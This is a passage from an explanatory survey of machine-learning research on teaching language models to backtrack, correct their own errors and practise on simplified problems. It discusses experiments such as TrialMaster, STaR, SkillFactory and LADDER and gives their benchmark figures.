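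The third row tests whether a model should learn to write the failed steps or only to read them. The failed steps were left out of the loss, so the model still saw them as context but was not trained to produce them. This lowered the score by 13 points. An and colleagues think that TrialMaster benefited from trying out branches that might fail, because doing so gave it a fuller view of the problem. The model in the third row did explore less, making 13,600 calls to Lean across the test compared with roughly 18,000 for the full version. The second row shows that long detours also hurt performance.

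The gap between the first and last rows again partly reflects how many chances each model had. A model trained only on correct steps has no way to go back, so it usually fails after its first wrong turn. An and colleagues therefore also paired such a model with an outside program that requested several candidate steps at each state and did the backtracking. The best version proved 88.4% of the theorems, almost the same as TrialMaster, but it needed 31,101 calls to Lean, 72% more than TrialMaster. The main benefit of training on demonstrations of failure, compared with a search run from outside, was that the model needed fewer calls to Lean.

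### Errors in pretraining and errors added later

TrialMaster learned to backtrack during fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about fine-tuning in *How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade-School Math Problems*, a companion to their work on planning. They used the same synthetic word problems, in which each sentence of a solution computes one quantity from earlier ones. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity before computing everything it depends on.

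To demonstrate recovery, a program inserted mistakes of this kind into the solutions. Before each correct sentence, with a fixed probability, it added the name of a quantity that was not ready, followed by a marker for going back. The researchers pretrained models on either these solutions or clean ones, using the same number of tokens for each, so the training data with mistakes covered fewer problems. The training problems had at most 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose from 78% with clean solutions to 94% when the probability of inserting a mistake was one half.

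Counting the mistakes in the loss made little difference here, unlike in the work on proofs, probably because the inserted mistakes were isolated names picked at random from everything that was not ready. With a mistake probability of 20%, the correct sentence still followed 80% of the time, and the rest was spread over many wrong names. A model that writes the most likely continuation therefore rarely writes one of these mistakes. The models trained at this rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. In the logic proofs, a failed branch was a real attempt with consequences, and the model could benefit from learning to make it.

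The mistakes did not have to be real. In one version, the program took a quantity from a later sentence in the solution and inserted it too early, without checking whether it was ready. At a rate of 20%, this worked almost as well as using real mistakes on many of the tests. At 50%, average accuracy fell to about 75%, compared with 92% for clean data.

Ye and colleagues also studied detecting mistakes separately from correcting them. They used a simple probe to read the internal state of a model pretrained only on error-free solutions. Just after the model had named a quantity too early, the probe detected the mistake about 60% of the time. But when the researchers used the probe to send the model back for another random try, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to about 80%.

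Ye and colleagues then took models pretrained on clean solutions and fine-tuned them on solutions with mistakes. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. This did not help significantly, even though the fine-tuning ran for about as long as pretraining. Averaged over all the tests, the model pretrained on clean solutions scored 91.8%, the LoRA versions scored between about 85% and 93%, and a model pretrained on solutions with mistakes at the same rate scored about 96%. Fine-tuning all the parameters raised the score to 96.9%, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should include mistakes and corrections in pretraining rather than rely on fine-tuning to add them.

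Tsui's results seem to contradict this. Tsui planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and checked whether the model still reached the right result. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's answer) / (success rate when the error is in the user's message).

Language models without reasoning training often fail to correct an error in their own answer that they would correct in a user's message. For example, such a model would explain the mistake if a user said that 1 + 1 = 3, but would often stop without correcting the same sentence if it were planted in its own answer. Tsui measured this blind spot with a score that is 0 when a model corrects both kinds of error equally often, and the average across 14 such models was 64.5%. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on only 5,306 traces from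 reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of those traces were not about mathematics, though most of the tests were.

The two results are compatible given what each model had learned before fine-tuning. Llama was trained on a great deal of text in which people correct mistakes, including other people's. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models could already make the corrections and only needed a prompt to start. Priming Llama with backtracking for Countdown may have similarly brought out an existing ability. The model of Ye and colleagues was trained only on clean solutions, so it had no such ability to bring out. In their experiment, small changes to the parameters were not enough to create one. Full fine-tuning could, but it required substantial resources.

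Tsui's percentages are for planted errors, and the results were worse for errors that models made themselves. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of the errors.

### One long search or many short attempts

The comparisons in *Stream of Search* and in the work on proofs gave the searching model more chances. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by giving both kinds of model the same amount of test-time computation. A search model wrote one long trace with backtracking. A direct model, trained only on the successful path from each trace, wrote many short solutions independently and succeeded if at least one was correct.

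The direct model performed better in Countdown at every budget, while the search model performed better in Sudoku. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search. A Countdown solution with four numbers has three moves, so starting again loses little work. The Sudoku puzzles had about 60 empty cells, and starting again discards all the cells the model had already filled correctly.

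The Countdown result suggests that much of the advantage in *Stream of Search* came from the number of attempts. It doesn't show that trial and error is useless for Countdown, because drawing many samples and checking each one is also trial and error. This kind of trial and error happens outside the trace and requires a way to recognise a correct answer, which is easy in both games but not in many real problems.

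Qin and colleagues also found that the search model had copied the weaknesses of the depth-first program that produced all of its Countdown traces. That program solved 57% of the training puzzles. The model tended to solve the same puzzles as the program and to make many mistakes where the program did. The direct model had no search to copy, and most of the puzzles it could solve took it ten attempts or fewer, including many on which the program took far longer.

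As model size increased from 3 million to 144 million parameters, the direct model kept improving at Countdown, but the search model did not improve and remained close to the limit set by its teacher. In Sudoku, the teacher solved about 98% of the puzzles, which left plenty of room for improvement, and larger search models did better.

Two changes to the traces helped in Countdown. Using traces from a mixture of 32 search programs raised the search model's accuracy, though not above the direct model's. Leaving the last step of each attempt out of the traces made the two models about equally accurate. Qin and colleagues think the model could do this step internally, and that writing out every step had stopped it from doing so.

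After GRPO on the same training puzzles, the search model's searches resembled its teacher's less, and it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles at the full trace length, compared with the teacher's 57%. The direct model also improved on single attempts, to about 42%, but its samples became so similar that drawing more of them helped much less than before. A demonstrated search can therefore be a good starting point for RL even if it is a poor final method.

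### Errors the model would not have made

In all these demonstrations, a program made the mistakes. Wu and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to correct such mistakes will also correct its own. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

For each model and task, they trained one version on only correct traces and another on a set in which a fifth of the traces contained one to four planted errors. For example, working out 1234 × 5678 involves adding 9,872 and 86,380, which gives 96,252. A planted carrying error would change this sum to 106,252. The next line marked the mistake, and the line after that gave the correct sum. They excluded the planted error itself from the loss.

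The gains in accuracy were small. In multiplication they were under 5 percentage points. In Sudoku, the Qwen and Llama models gained about 10 points and the Gemma model gained nothing.

To see why, the researchers cut traces off right after an error and let the trained model continue. They had planted some of the errors, and the rest were natural errors made by the twin model that had trained only on correct traces.

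| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | noticed | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | noticed | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | noticed | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | corrected | 99% | 40% |

The model also often wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. Sampling with more randomness made little difference.

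Wu and colleagues tested whether the planted errors were realistic for multiplication. They took 100 natural errors from each model and ran their error generator 10,000 times at the same point in each trace. It reproduced at least 95% of the errors digit for digit. So the training data covered the kinds of error the models make, but the models still did not learn to handle them.

Planted and natural errors tend to occur at different steps. The generator plants errors at random steps, and at most of these the model would have written the correct result. The planted 106,252 then differs from the 96,252 that the model predicts, and the model can learn to announce a mistake whenever a step differs from its own prediction. This rule fails for natural errors. If the model writes 106,252 by itself, that is its prediction, so there is no difference to detect, and calculating again gives 106,252 again.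 Wu and colleagues did not establish the mechanism, but this account would explain both the missed errors and the repeated ones. Their natural errors came from a twin of the tested model, which should be prone to much the same errors.

The account also suggests why demonstrations worked better in the searches. In Countdown, the steps leading to a dead end are usually all correct, and the model only has to compare its result, such as 48, with the target of 32 at the top of the trace. In the logic proofs, Lean supplied the state after every step. The model did not have to doubt its own calculation in either case. The word problems of Ye and colleagues are an intermediate case, since the model's internal state often reflected the mistake once the model had named the quantity.

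Wu and colleagues' Sudoku results don't fully fit this explanation. Many wrong Sudoku moves break a rule that the model could check against the board, yet Qwen detected only 8% of the natural errors. The amount of training may matter too. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their models briefly on about 40,000 examples, while Ye and colleagues' models learned from mistakes throughout pretraining.

### The wording of a correction

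A model can easily reproduce the text of a correction. In tests, every instruction TrialMaster wrote to go back was in the right format and gave the number of an existing state. This shows that it had learned how to write these instructions, but only the success rates show that going back was useful. The models of Wu and colleagues announced mistakes and then repeated them, so their announcements did much less to correct their work.

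Larger models can show the same split. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares two kinds of trace in which Qwen3-8B reconsidered its answer to a mathematics problem: those where it changed a wrong answer to the right one, and those where it kept an answer that was already right. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on varying mixtures of the two. The best and worst mixtures differed by only 1.7 percentage points, though more traces of the first kind should have helped if models learned to correct themselves from examples of correction. Training on traces with more reconsidering did raise accuracy, mainly because the models' first answers were right more often. It did little for their ability to fix wrong answers.

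If the mismatch between planted and natural errors is the problem, demonstrations should work better when they start from the model's own failures. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut a model's failed traces in half, had the same model continue each truncated trace several times, and kept the continuations that reached the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these continuations, with the truncated traces as context but excluded from the loss. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME competition from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after rejection fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary correct traces.

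That is a modest advantage, and its cause is uncertain. Nobody checked whether the first half of each failed trace contained the error, so some of the "recoveries" may have continued from reasoning that was still correct. The model was also a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so it had already trained on a stronger model's traces, which were full of corrections. Because the model wrote every recovery itself, the method could only teach it recoveries that it already sometimes managed. The same limit applies to the retry traces of SkillFactory, another method that builds its demonstrations from a model's own attempts.

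## Fine-tuning on a model's own traces

Rejection fine-tuning trains a model only on its successful traces. It is older and simpler than building demonstrations from the model's failures, which is a fairly recent idea. Most later methods are variations on the version that *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced.

### How STaR works

Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a large set of questions that came with answers but no reasoning. They also had about ten worked examples that showed reasoning. Each round of training goes like this:

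1. The model reads the worked examples and then a question, and writes a trace and an answer. It does this for every question.
2. The researchers keep each trace that ends in the known answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. If the new trace ends in that answer, the researchers keep it and delete the hint, as if the model had reached the answer unaided.
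4. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the traces they kept, and use the result to start the next round.

One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The answer "grocery cart" is marked as correct, so the model only has to explain why it fits. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization, and they added it because the loop otherwise stalls once the model stops solving new questions.

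Hints made a large difference on some tasks and almost none on others. With hints, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from below 1% to 32% after a single round. Without them, it generally had to master sums of one length before it improved on the next. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy was 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. On GSM8K, accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, and hinted traces covered only 0.5% of the training questions.

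These gains don't require a new strategy. The worked examples already contained the column-by-column addition method, and GPT-J learned to carry it out reliably. CommonsenseQA offers five answer choices, so a random guess passes the filter for correct answers a fifth of the time, and some traces with correct answers just restated the question as if it were an argument.

### What a filter on correct answers keeps

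Suppose a model uses strategy i in a share pᵢ of its traces and succeeds with it at a rate aᵢ. Among the traces that pass the filter, the share of that strategy is

pᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ.

Suppose the model uses trial and error in 90% of its traces and succeeds half the time, and works backwards in the other 10% and succeeds 60% of the time. If only successful traces are kept for fine-tuning, working backwards makes up about 12% of them (0.06 out of 0.51). If each round of fine-tuning reproduced the mixture exactly and the success rates stayed the same, working backwards would take about 12 rounds to become as common as trial and error. A strategy the model never used would not appear in the kept traces, so its share would stay at zero.

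STaR narrows the data further because it samples at low temperature, so the model nearly always writes its most likely continuation. If the opening words decide the strategy, a model that favours trial and error nine times out of ten will use it on almost every question. The data will then include working backwards only when it is the likelier opening for a question or when the hints lead the model to it.

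Making sampling more random would bring in rarer strategies, but Zelikman and colleagues found that it made the trained models worse. It produced more traces that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and in the addition task the written steps became nonsense.

RRV and colleagues found that one round of STaR on GSM8K raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average accuracy on six sets of harder mathematics problems from 11.1% to 13.0% with one sample per problem. With 64 samples, the average was 46.3% both before and after training. The model became more likely to produce correct answers it could already reach, but the share of problems it could solve within 64 samples did not grow. STaR lowered both averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a stronger model.

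### Many solutions to the same question

RRV and colleagues tried to widen the range of approaches in the training data by using heuristics from *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya's book on problem solving. These include working backwards, solving an analogous problem and splitting a problem into parts. For each heuristic, they gave Llama a description and four worked examples, then asked it to solve a GSM8K question using that heuristic.

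The researchers drew 128 samples for every pairing of question and heuristic and discarded those with wrong answers. A reward model, trained by others to score responses, then picked the sample that best followed the heuristic. This left 7,112 questions with up to 64 solutions each, chosen from roughly 58 million samples. They fine-tuned Llama on these solutions without the instructions that had produced them, and then ran GRPO on a different, harder set of problems.

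| Fine-tuning before RL | Average pass@64 before RL | Average pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| STaR | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 2 heuristics | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| 4 heuristics | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| 8 heuristics | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| 16 heuristics | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 32 heuristics | 48.0% | 45.2% |
| 64 heuristics | 48.2% | 47.6% |

The model trained on 16 heuristics finished almost four points higher on pass@64 than the model that had RL alone. Much of that gap arose because RL lowered pass@64 for every model except the one trained on 16 heuristics, where it stayed about level. The varied solutions seem to have helped mainly by preserving the model's range during RL. Accuracy on single answers was only slightly higher, at 18.4% compared with 16.9% for RL alone.

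The results also vary irregularly with the number of heuristics. Two, four and eight heuristics did no better than none, and 32 did much worse than 16. RRV and colleagues suggest that 16 works best because GRPO sampled 16 traces per question, so each group could include most of the heuristics. But even if the model used all 16 equally often, a random group would contain only about ten of them. A second experiment, with Qwen and groups of eight, gives their explanation some support, since eight heuristics gave the best result on three of four benchmarks.

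A simpler explanation is that training runs vary. The error bars in the paper come from sampling each trained model three times, so they don't show how much scores would vary between training runs. The benchmarks are also small. On AIME 2025, pass@64 rose from 16.9% to 23.3%, or about two problems out of 30.

The models with more heuristics also trained on more data, about 114,000 traces for 16 heuristics compared with about 7,200 for STaR. To test whether the extra data explained the gains, RRV and colleagues trained two models on 7,408 traces each. The first trained on 7,408 questions with one ordinary solution each, and the second on 463 questions with 16 approaches each. After RL, the second model did better at every k, by about 7% in relative terms, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the gains. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heuristics from the effect of repeating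 questions. That would require a third model trained on 16 ordinary solutions to each of the 463 questions.

The benefit extended to at least one task outside mathematics, which was assigning people to teams after reading a story about them. The models with 32 and 64 heuristics scored about 39% on this task after RL, compared with 23.5% for RL alone.

### Why variety could help RL

RRV and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the benefit. Consider the point in a trace where the model chooses its next token, and suppose that a sampled trace succeeds. The update raises the probability of the token it chose by approximately

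- ηAε², if the model already gave that token a probability of 1 − ε,
- ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N), if N tokens were about equally likely.

Here η is the size of the training step and A is the advantage. For a model that gives one opening a probability of 99%, ε is 0.01 and ε² is 0.0001. The factor is 0.25 with two equally likely openings, 0.19 with four, and 0.059 with 16, which is still almost 600 times as large as 0.0001. So success hardly changes a model that almost always uses one opening, while a model with 16 equally likely openings changes noticeably, though more gradually than a model with two.

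The first formula covers only the case where a confident model samples its most likely token. A more general formula in the paper's appendix also covers unlikely tokens. If the model samples an opening with a probability of 0.01 and succeeds, the factor is about 0.02, or 200 times the factor for the most likely token. A confident model can therefore still switch to a different opening, but it rarely samples the alternative, which would appear in only about 15% of groups of 16.

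When a trace fails, the sampled token loses probability, and RRV and colleagues prove that nearly all of that probability goes to the other likely tokens. If four openings are equally likely, a failure on one makes each of the other three more likely. They argue that this leads a model to combine approaches in a single response. The proof covers a single choice of token, so it explains why a model would switch to another approach after failures, but it does not establish that the model will switch partway through a trace, which it must do to combine two approaches.

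The evidence for combination comes from GPT-4o-mini's labels of the heuristics in one trace for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. For the model with 16 heuristics, the number of traces with more than one rose from 7 (23.3%) before RL to 17 (56.7%) after it. With so few traces, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 57 percentage points.

It is less clear how much the combinations helped. At least one of the heuristics affects only tone, telling the model to express determination and hope. The count also includes traces with wrong answers. In the paper's example, the model has to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. After RL, the model restates the problem, breaks it into steps and considers a simpler analogous problem, but arrives at 35/128 instead of the correct 115/256.

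Llama wrote all of its own training traces, but it got the heuristics from Pólya's descriptions and the worked examples, and an outside reward model judged which traces followed them best. RRV and colleagues think that the approaches were probably already in Llama's pretraining text, and that their method brings out and strengthens them. In that case, the prompts determined which of Llama's existing approaches were strengthened.

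### Turning attempts into retries

In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) also trained models on text the models had written themselves, but they rearranged it first. The model attempted each question 64 times, using four prompts. It then wrote several critiques of each attempt, each ending in a verdict on whether the answer was right. The researchers kept only the critiques with an accurate verdict.

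A program then takes a random selection of right and wrong attempts, each followed by its critique, and joins them with phrases such as "Let me reconsider". The last attempt is always correct. The model learns from the assembled trace, which shows it failing, noticing the failure and trying again, although it never wrote such a sequence itself.

Wu and colleagues found that training on planted errors did little to help models fix their own mistakes. SkillFactory uses the model's own errors, which removes the mismatch between the errors in the training data and those the model makes. But the model wrote each attempt without seeing the previous one, so the traces demonstrate starting again rather than repair. Starting again suits a game like Countdown.

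In the main experiment, the researchers used fine-tuning and GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles with three numbers. They then tested the model on puzzles with four to six numbers, and on other tasks such as multiplication and word games.

| Training before RL | Harder Countdown, before RL | Harder Countdown, after RL | Average over all tasks, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 15.8% | 31.9% |
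| STaR | 2.6% | 9.7% | 30.2% |
| SkillFactory | 2.8% | 25.1% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 11.7% | 21.2% | 35.9% |

The STaR and SkillFactory models were fine-tuned on text from the same model and performed almost the same on the harder puzzles before RL. After RL, the SkillFactory model solved more than twice as many, while the STaR model did worse than a model with no fine-tuning. Testing only before RL would not have shown this difference, and R1's traces would have ranked far ahead.

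The checking that the model learned was less reliable outside Countdown. Sprague and colleagues scored how well it recognised correct answers, with 1 being perfect. The model scored 0.96 on three-number Countdown and 0.35 on three-digit multiplication. It still checked its answers on multiplication, but it often failed to recognise correct ones.

Sprague and colleagues describe their method as a way to teach skills the base model doesn't show. That description fits the whole retry trace, but the model already produced attempts and critiques when asked. The program put these in order, and the known answers determined which critiques were accurate.

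### Traces that end in a wrong answer

SkillFactory includes wrong attempts but always ends with a right one. Experiments that trained on traces with wrong final answers have given conflicting results.

RRV and colleagues repeated their procedure with solutions that followed the heuristics but reached wrong answers. On all six benchmarks, models trained on these solutions did worse after RL than models trained with RL alone, and their average accuracy did not improve as the number of heuristics grew. But in Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiments, wrong Countdown solutions prepared Llama for RL as well as correct ones did.

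A third result goes further and favours keeping wrong answers. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten the traces of reasoning models. They had a reasoning model attempt 1,000 difficult problems, then looked for the shortest opening of each trace that let a model without reasoning training finish the problem. The reasoning model then trained on these openings, or on the whole trace if no opening was enough. Training on all 1,000 examples gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition. Training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%.

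That comparison is weak evidence that wrong answers are useful in themselves, because the larger set had more than twice as many examples and the filter mostly removed long traces on hard problems. Each competition had 30 problems, and each of these scores corresponds to a whole number of problems solved, so the scores may be based on one answer per problem. If so, the gaps would be two problems and six problems.

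The conflict between RRV and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues is harder to dismiss, but several differences could explain it. One is that the steps of a failed Countdown search are usually correct, whereas GSM8K problems have short, direct solutions, and a trace that gets one wrong usually contains a false step that the model presents as true. Training on such traces teaches the false steps along with the heuristic.

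The amounts also differed. Gandhi and colleagues used 1,000 wrong solutions, while 16 heuristics could supply more than 100,000. The Countdown experiment used the same game for priming and RL, but RRV and colleagues fine-tuned on school problems and ran RL on much harder ones, where a weakened model would produce fewer correct solutions to learn from. The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered. I expect the first to matter most, because it affects what the model learns from every trace.

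### A model's own traces or a teacher's

A stronger model can write better solutions than the student, and it may use strategies the student lacks. Several experiments have tested whether its traces also make better training data.

RRV and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each GSM8K question from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about ten times the size of Llama. They then trained a copy of Llama on these solutions, using the same fine-tuning and RL as before. The model trained on its own 16 heuristics did better at pass@64 and about as well or better on single answers. Its data was also more varied. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains, was 13.8 for 16 of Llama's solutions and 10.95 for 16 of QwQ's.

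However, the researchers had asked Llama for 16 different approaches, but sampled QwQ 16 times without asking for variety. With the same instructions, QwQ might have produced equally varied solutions. They also capped responses at 3,072 tokens during RL, which put a student that had learned to write as long as a reasoning model at a disadvantage.

Sprague and colleagues found that the better source of traces depended on the amount of data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a broad set of questions, then applied RL. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, SkillFactory averaged 42.1% on four science and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.5% for QwQ's traces. With 10,000 examples, SkillFactory averaged 40.6% and QwQ's traces 42.5%. They think their method teaches its few skills early, while a student can keep learning new strategies and knowledge from a teacher.

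In *Hint Tuning*, the better source depended on the student. These are average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Student | Before fine-tuning | After external traces | After its own shortened traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 59.3% | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 40.7% | 43.4% | 40.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 48.3% | 51.8% | 48.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 51.6% | 57.2% | 50.9% |

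Fan and colleagues argue that a model's own traces are better because they match how it already writes. The first row fits this explanation, as does a smaller test in which a model's own traces beat DeepSeek-R1's. The other three students improved with external traces but not with their own. These students had already learned to reason from R1's traces, so the external traces may have matched how they already wrote. Their own traces were also cut short to save tokens, which could have lowered accuracy.

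The fit between teacher and student also mattered in physics. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the R1-distilled 7B model on correct traces from three teachers. Its score on new problems of the same kind rose from 39.4% to 58.4% with traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest of the three teachers at these problems. With traces from the two larger teachers, it rose to only 50.4% and 47.3%. One of the larger teachers wrote much shorter traces than the student and the other wrote longer ones, and Woodward and colleagues suspect that the weakest teacher was the closest match to the student.

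They also trained the student with RL on its own attempts at the same problems:

| Test problems | Before | RL on own attempts | SFT on teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Same source, harder | 26.7% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| From textbooks and lecture notes | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| From research papers | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| TPBench, a private physics benchmark | 25.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |

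SFT on the teacher's traces worked better on problems like those in training, and RL worked better on other problems. SFT also cut explicit backtracking from 24.2 to 14.4 instances per trace, while RL left the average almost unchanged. These results don't show that RL transferred better because the student wrote its own traces, since RL also differs from SFT in other ways, such as learning from failures. SFT on the student's own correct traces would be a fairer comparison.

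### Same author, different reasoning

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had the R1-distilled 7B model write two sets of 800 correct traces. The model saw only the question when writing one set, and also saw a full solution, including the reasoning, when writing the other. They then used the same training method to fine-tune the same model on each set, without the solutions in the prompt.

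| Fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Traces written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Traces written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

The traces written with help were about 2,000 tokens long, compared with about 12,000 for those written without it. In a related test, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per response without help and 9 times with a full solution. A model that can see the solution does not need to try things out or check its results. Training on these traces teaches it to write with the same confidence when it has no solution to follow.

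STaR's hints carry this risk too, though probably a smaller one, because they reveal only the final answer. When Kim and colleagues showed the model the final write-up of a solution without the reasoning behind it, its traces were nearly as long and hesitant as those it wrote without help.

The same problem appeared with SDPO. In this method, the model writes its own trace, then learns to match the token probabilities it would have given if it had seen the solution. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a worse failure on Qwen3-8B-Base, where SDPO reduced the score to zero within 20 steps.

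Kim and colleagues tested whether the lost hesitation contributed to the drop in accuracy by running GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express hesitation. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This supports their explanation, but words like "check" and "actually" also have ordinary uses in a trace, so the penalty may have disrupted more than the expression of doubt.

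SDPO does work well in some settings. It beat GRPO on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question, where test questions closely resembled the training ones. In mathematics, it learned sets of up to 128 training questions quickly and with much shorter responses, but its accuracy on unfamiliar competition problems dropped. Confident, direct solutions seem to be enough for types of problem a model has practised, but they seem to prepare it poorly for problems it has not seen.

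On this evidence, the reasoning in a trace matters more than who wrote it. When the author stayed the same, changing the content lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 51% to 20%, and using the retry format raised scores on harder Countdown problems from 9.7% to 25.1% after RL. Changing the author sometimes improved results and sometimes worsened them, and it usually changed the length and style of the traces too. Authorship still matters indirectly, because a small model learns more easily from traces similar to its own writing.

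The fact that a model wrote its own traces is also weak evidence about where the strategies in them came from. STaR, which mostly left the choice of approach to the model, did not widen the range of problems Llama could solve. The methods that did better used plans supplied by people, either as Pólya's heuristics or as a program that arranged attempts into retries.

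## Problem simplification, by the model and by the training procedure

A language model can simplify a problem in its own trace, as the Countdown player did by replacing 30 and 25 with their difference. To do so, it has to choose an easier version of the problem, solve it and apply the result to the original.

A training procedure can also simplify problems. The developers, or a model following their prompts, write easier versions of hard problems, and the model being trained practises on these as separate questions. The training data need not include a trace that connects an easy problem with the hard one it came from. The model may become much better at the hard problems, but the people who designed the procedure decided to simplify them.

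*SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song et al., 2026) defines simplification in a trace as temporarily changing a problem to a simpler version to gain insight, check a formula or explore an approach, and lists it separately from splitting a problem into parts. Simplification can still be hard to identify. One model had found a way to count the numbers in a range whose greatest common divisor with 28 is 2, and it tested the method on the numbers 3 to 9. The annotators disagreed about whether this was simplification, trying a particular case or checking the result by another route, and they kept all three labels.

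### Easier integrals as practice

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, trained models on easier versions of integrals that were too hard for them. One of their examples starts from

∫ (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx.

The procedure works like this:

1. A model writes easier variants of the integral, then easier variants of those, up to three levels down. One path leads to ∫ x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx, then to ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx, and then to ∫ 1/x² dx.
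2. The model in training samples answers to the variants, and a program checks them numerically. The program picks five random points between −10 and 10. Around each one, it compares the change in the proposed answer over a short interval with a numerical estimate of the integral. For ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx, the correct answer, arctan x, changes by about 0.0200 between 1.95 and 2.05, which matches the estimate. The wrong answer −1/x changes by about 0.0250 and fails, because the program allows an error of only 1%.
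3. GRPO makes the traces with correct answers more likely.

The published algorithm gives GRPO all the variants together, without sorting them by difficulty. The model can still progress from easy to hard, because it gets no useful signal from variants it always fails.

The variants are not always easier than the problems they come from, as this example shows. The denominator x⁴ + 2x² + 1 equals (x² + 1)², so the original integral reduces to ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx, which is also the variant two levels down. The variant between them is harder than both, and its answer combines logarithms and arctangents. Simonds and Yoshiyama report that many variants were harder than intended, and that in their experiments with Llama about 8% were effectively unsolvable.

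The model wrote the variants under detailed instructions. When the researchers asked only for easier versions, the results were repetitive. They therefore had the base model write a library of possible changes, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator, and suggested three to five of these in each prompt. The prompts asked for ten variants at a time and told the model to adopt a perspective, such as thinking like Euler. In the larger of their two experiments, they asked for 70% easier variants and 30% of equal difficulty. The model supplied the mathematics, but the prompts told it to simplify and suggested how, which qualifies Simonds and Yoshiyama's description of the learning as self-directed.

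### What the practice achieved

The smaller experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and 100 test integrals that GPT-4o could solve and Llama could not. Llama's starting accuracy of 1% therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose the integrals. After RL on about 5,000 variants of ten other integrals, its accuracy was 82%. With RL on the ten original integrals alone, its accuracy never rose above 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps.

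The variants clearly made RL work, whereas the original problems gave it almost nothing to reward. Simonds and Yoshiyama credit the gradual increase in difficulty, but the number of training problems also rose from ten to thousands. Training on 5,000 ordinary textbook integrals about as difficult as the variants would show whether it matters that the variants came from hard problems.

In the larger experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 9,000 variants of questions from past qualifying exams for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. The model's score on the 20 questions of the 2025 exam rose from 50% to 73%.

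The researchers then let the model train during the test. For each question it still got wrong, it generated about 800 variants and trained on them for 100 steps of RL. The researchers restored its earlier parameters before the next question. This extra training raised the score to 90%, compared with 80% for OpenAI's o1, which had no numerical checker.

The rise from 73% to 90% comes from three or four questions, and the scoring was more generous than before, because a question counted as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point in the 100 steps. A fairer comparison gives the 73% model 100 attempts per question, and the version that trained during the test still did better. The model without the earlier practice solved none of these extra questions, even when it trained during the test.

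One of the two questions that remained unsolved was

∫ e²ˣ(x² + x)/((xeˣ)⁴ + 1) dx.

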